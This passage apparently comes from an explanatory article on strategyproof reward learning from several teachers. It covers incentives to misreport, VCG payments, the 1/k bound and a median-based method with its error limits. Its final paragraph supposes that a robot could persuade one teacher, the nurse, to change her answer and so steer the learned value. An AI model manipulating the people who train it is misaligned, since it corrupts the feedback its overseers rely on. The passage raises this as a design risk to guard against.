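In the simplest case, a demonstration is one action and its reward is a whole number from 0 to M. A misleading action lowers the demonstrator's own reward by at least 1, and she can gain at most M from the robot's response. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if she cares more than M times as much about her own action as about the robot's. A smaller weight on her own action can still help. For a vote among three people with three options, the researchers calculate that caring equally about both actions reduces the share of manipulable preferences from 1/3 to 1/9.

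The condition is hard to meet for a household robot. The father demonstrates for a week, but the robot may pass his son for years, so he has good reason to put up with a week of long walks.

Payments can also discourage lying, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use them in training language models. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to others. Suppose the woman gains 2 if the robot squeezes past and the father loses 1. If he claims to lose 3, the robot goes round, but he has to pay the 2 that she loses to avoid a loss of 1, so he does better by telling the truth. The scheme requires a common unit for her time and his worry, and money is a poor unit if one of them is much richer. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical.

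### The price of a strategyproof method

In their own paper, they look for a method that needs no payments. They show that two existing methods, including the max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues, aren't strategyproof, and that a single strategic teacher can make one of them perform almost arbitrarily badly. But with k teachers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward.

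To see where that figure comes from, suppose one of 100 teachers always gets her way. She scores option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while everyone else scores A at 0 and B at 1. The robot picks A, for an average reward of 0.01, although B would have given almost 1. This is a worst case, and the loss is small if the teachers mostly agree.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It assumes that each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and gentleness, and works as follows:

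1. Estimate each teacher's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the teachers' weights, allowing for every value within the margins.
3. Score each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The method also assumes that the agent can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This is false in a narrow corridor, where the robot can't be gentler without being slower.

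If these assumptions hold, the most a teacher can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each teacher. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The limit also depends on whether the teacher's comparisons cover the full range of things the agent might do, because a lie could push the agent towards behaviour far from the best policy.

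The limit on the loss in average reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and one to k√(d/n), leaving out constants and slowly growing terms. The first part comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as more teachers join. The second comes from errors in estimating the teachers' weights and grows with the number of teachers. Doubling the number of teachers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant. The second part remains even if all the teachers actually share one reward function.

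The first part also assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group. This is reasonable if people's views are spread evenly around the middle, but not if a minority has much more at stake. In the earlier college-admissions example, no matter how many honest students the designer asked, the median would leave out the Pell Grant even if the minority stood to gain a great deal from it.

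A rule that protects against manipulation by teachers can also make it easier for the agent to influence what is learned. With the median, the robot needs to persuade only the nurse. If it gets her to say 20, the distance falls to 20 whatever the father says. To guard against both kinds of manipulation, a designer could take the median of the answers that all three teachers would have given under a fixed default policy, but the robot would then have to predict three answers instead of one.
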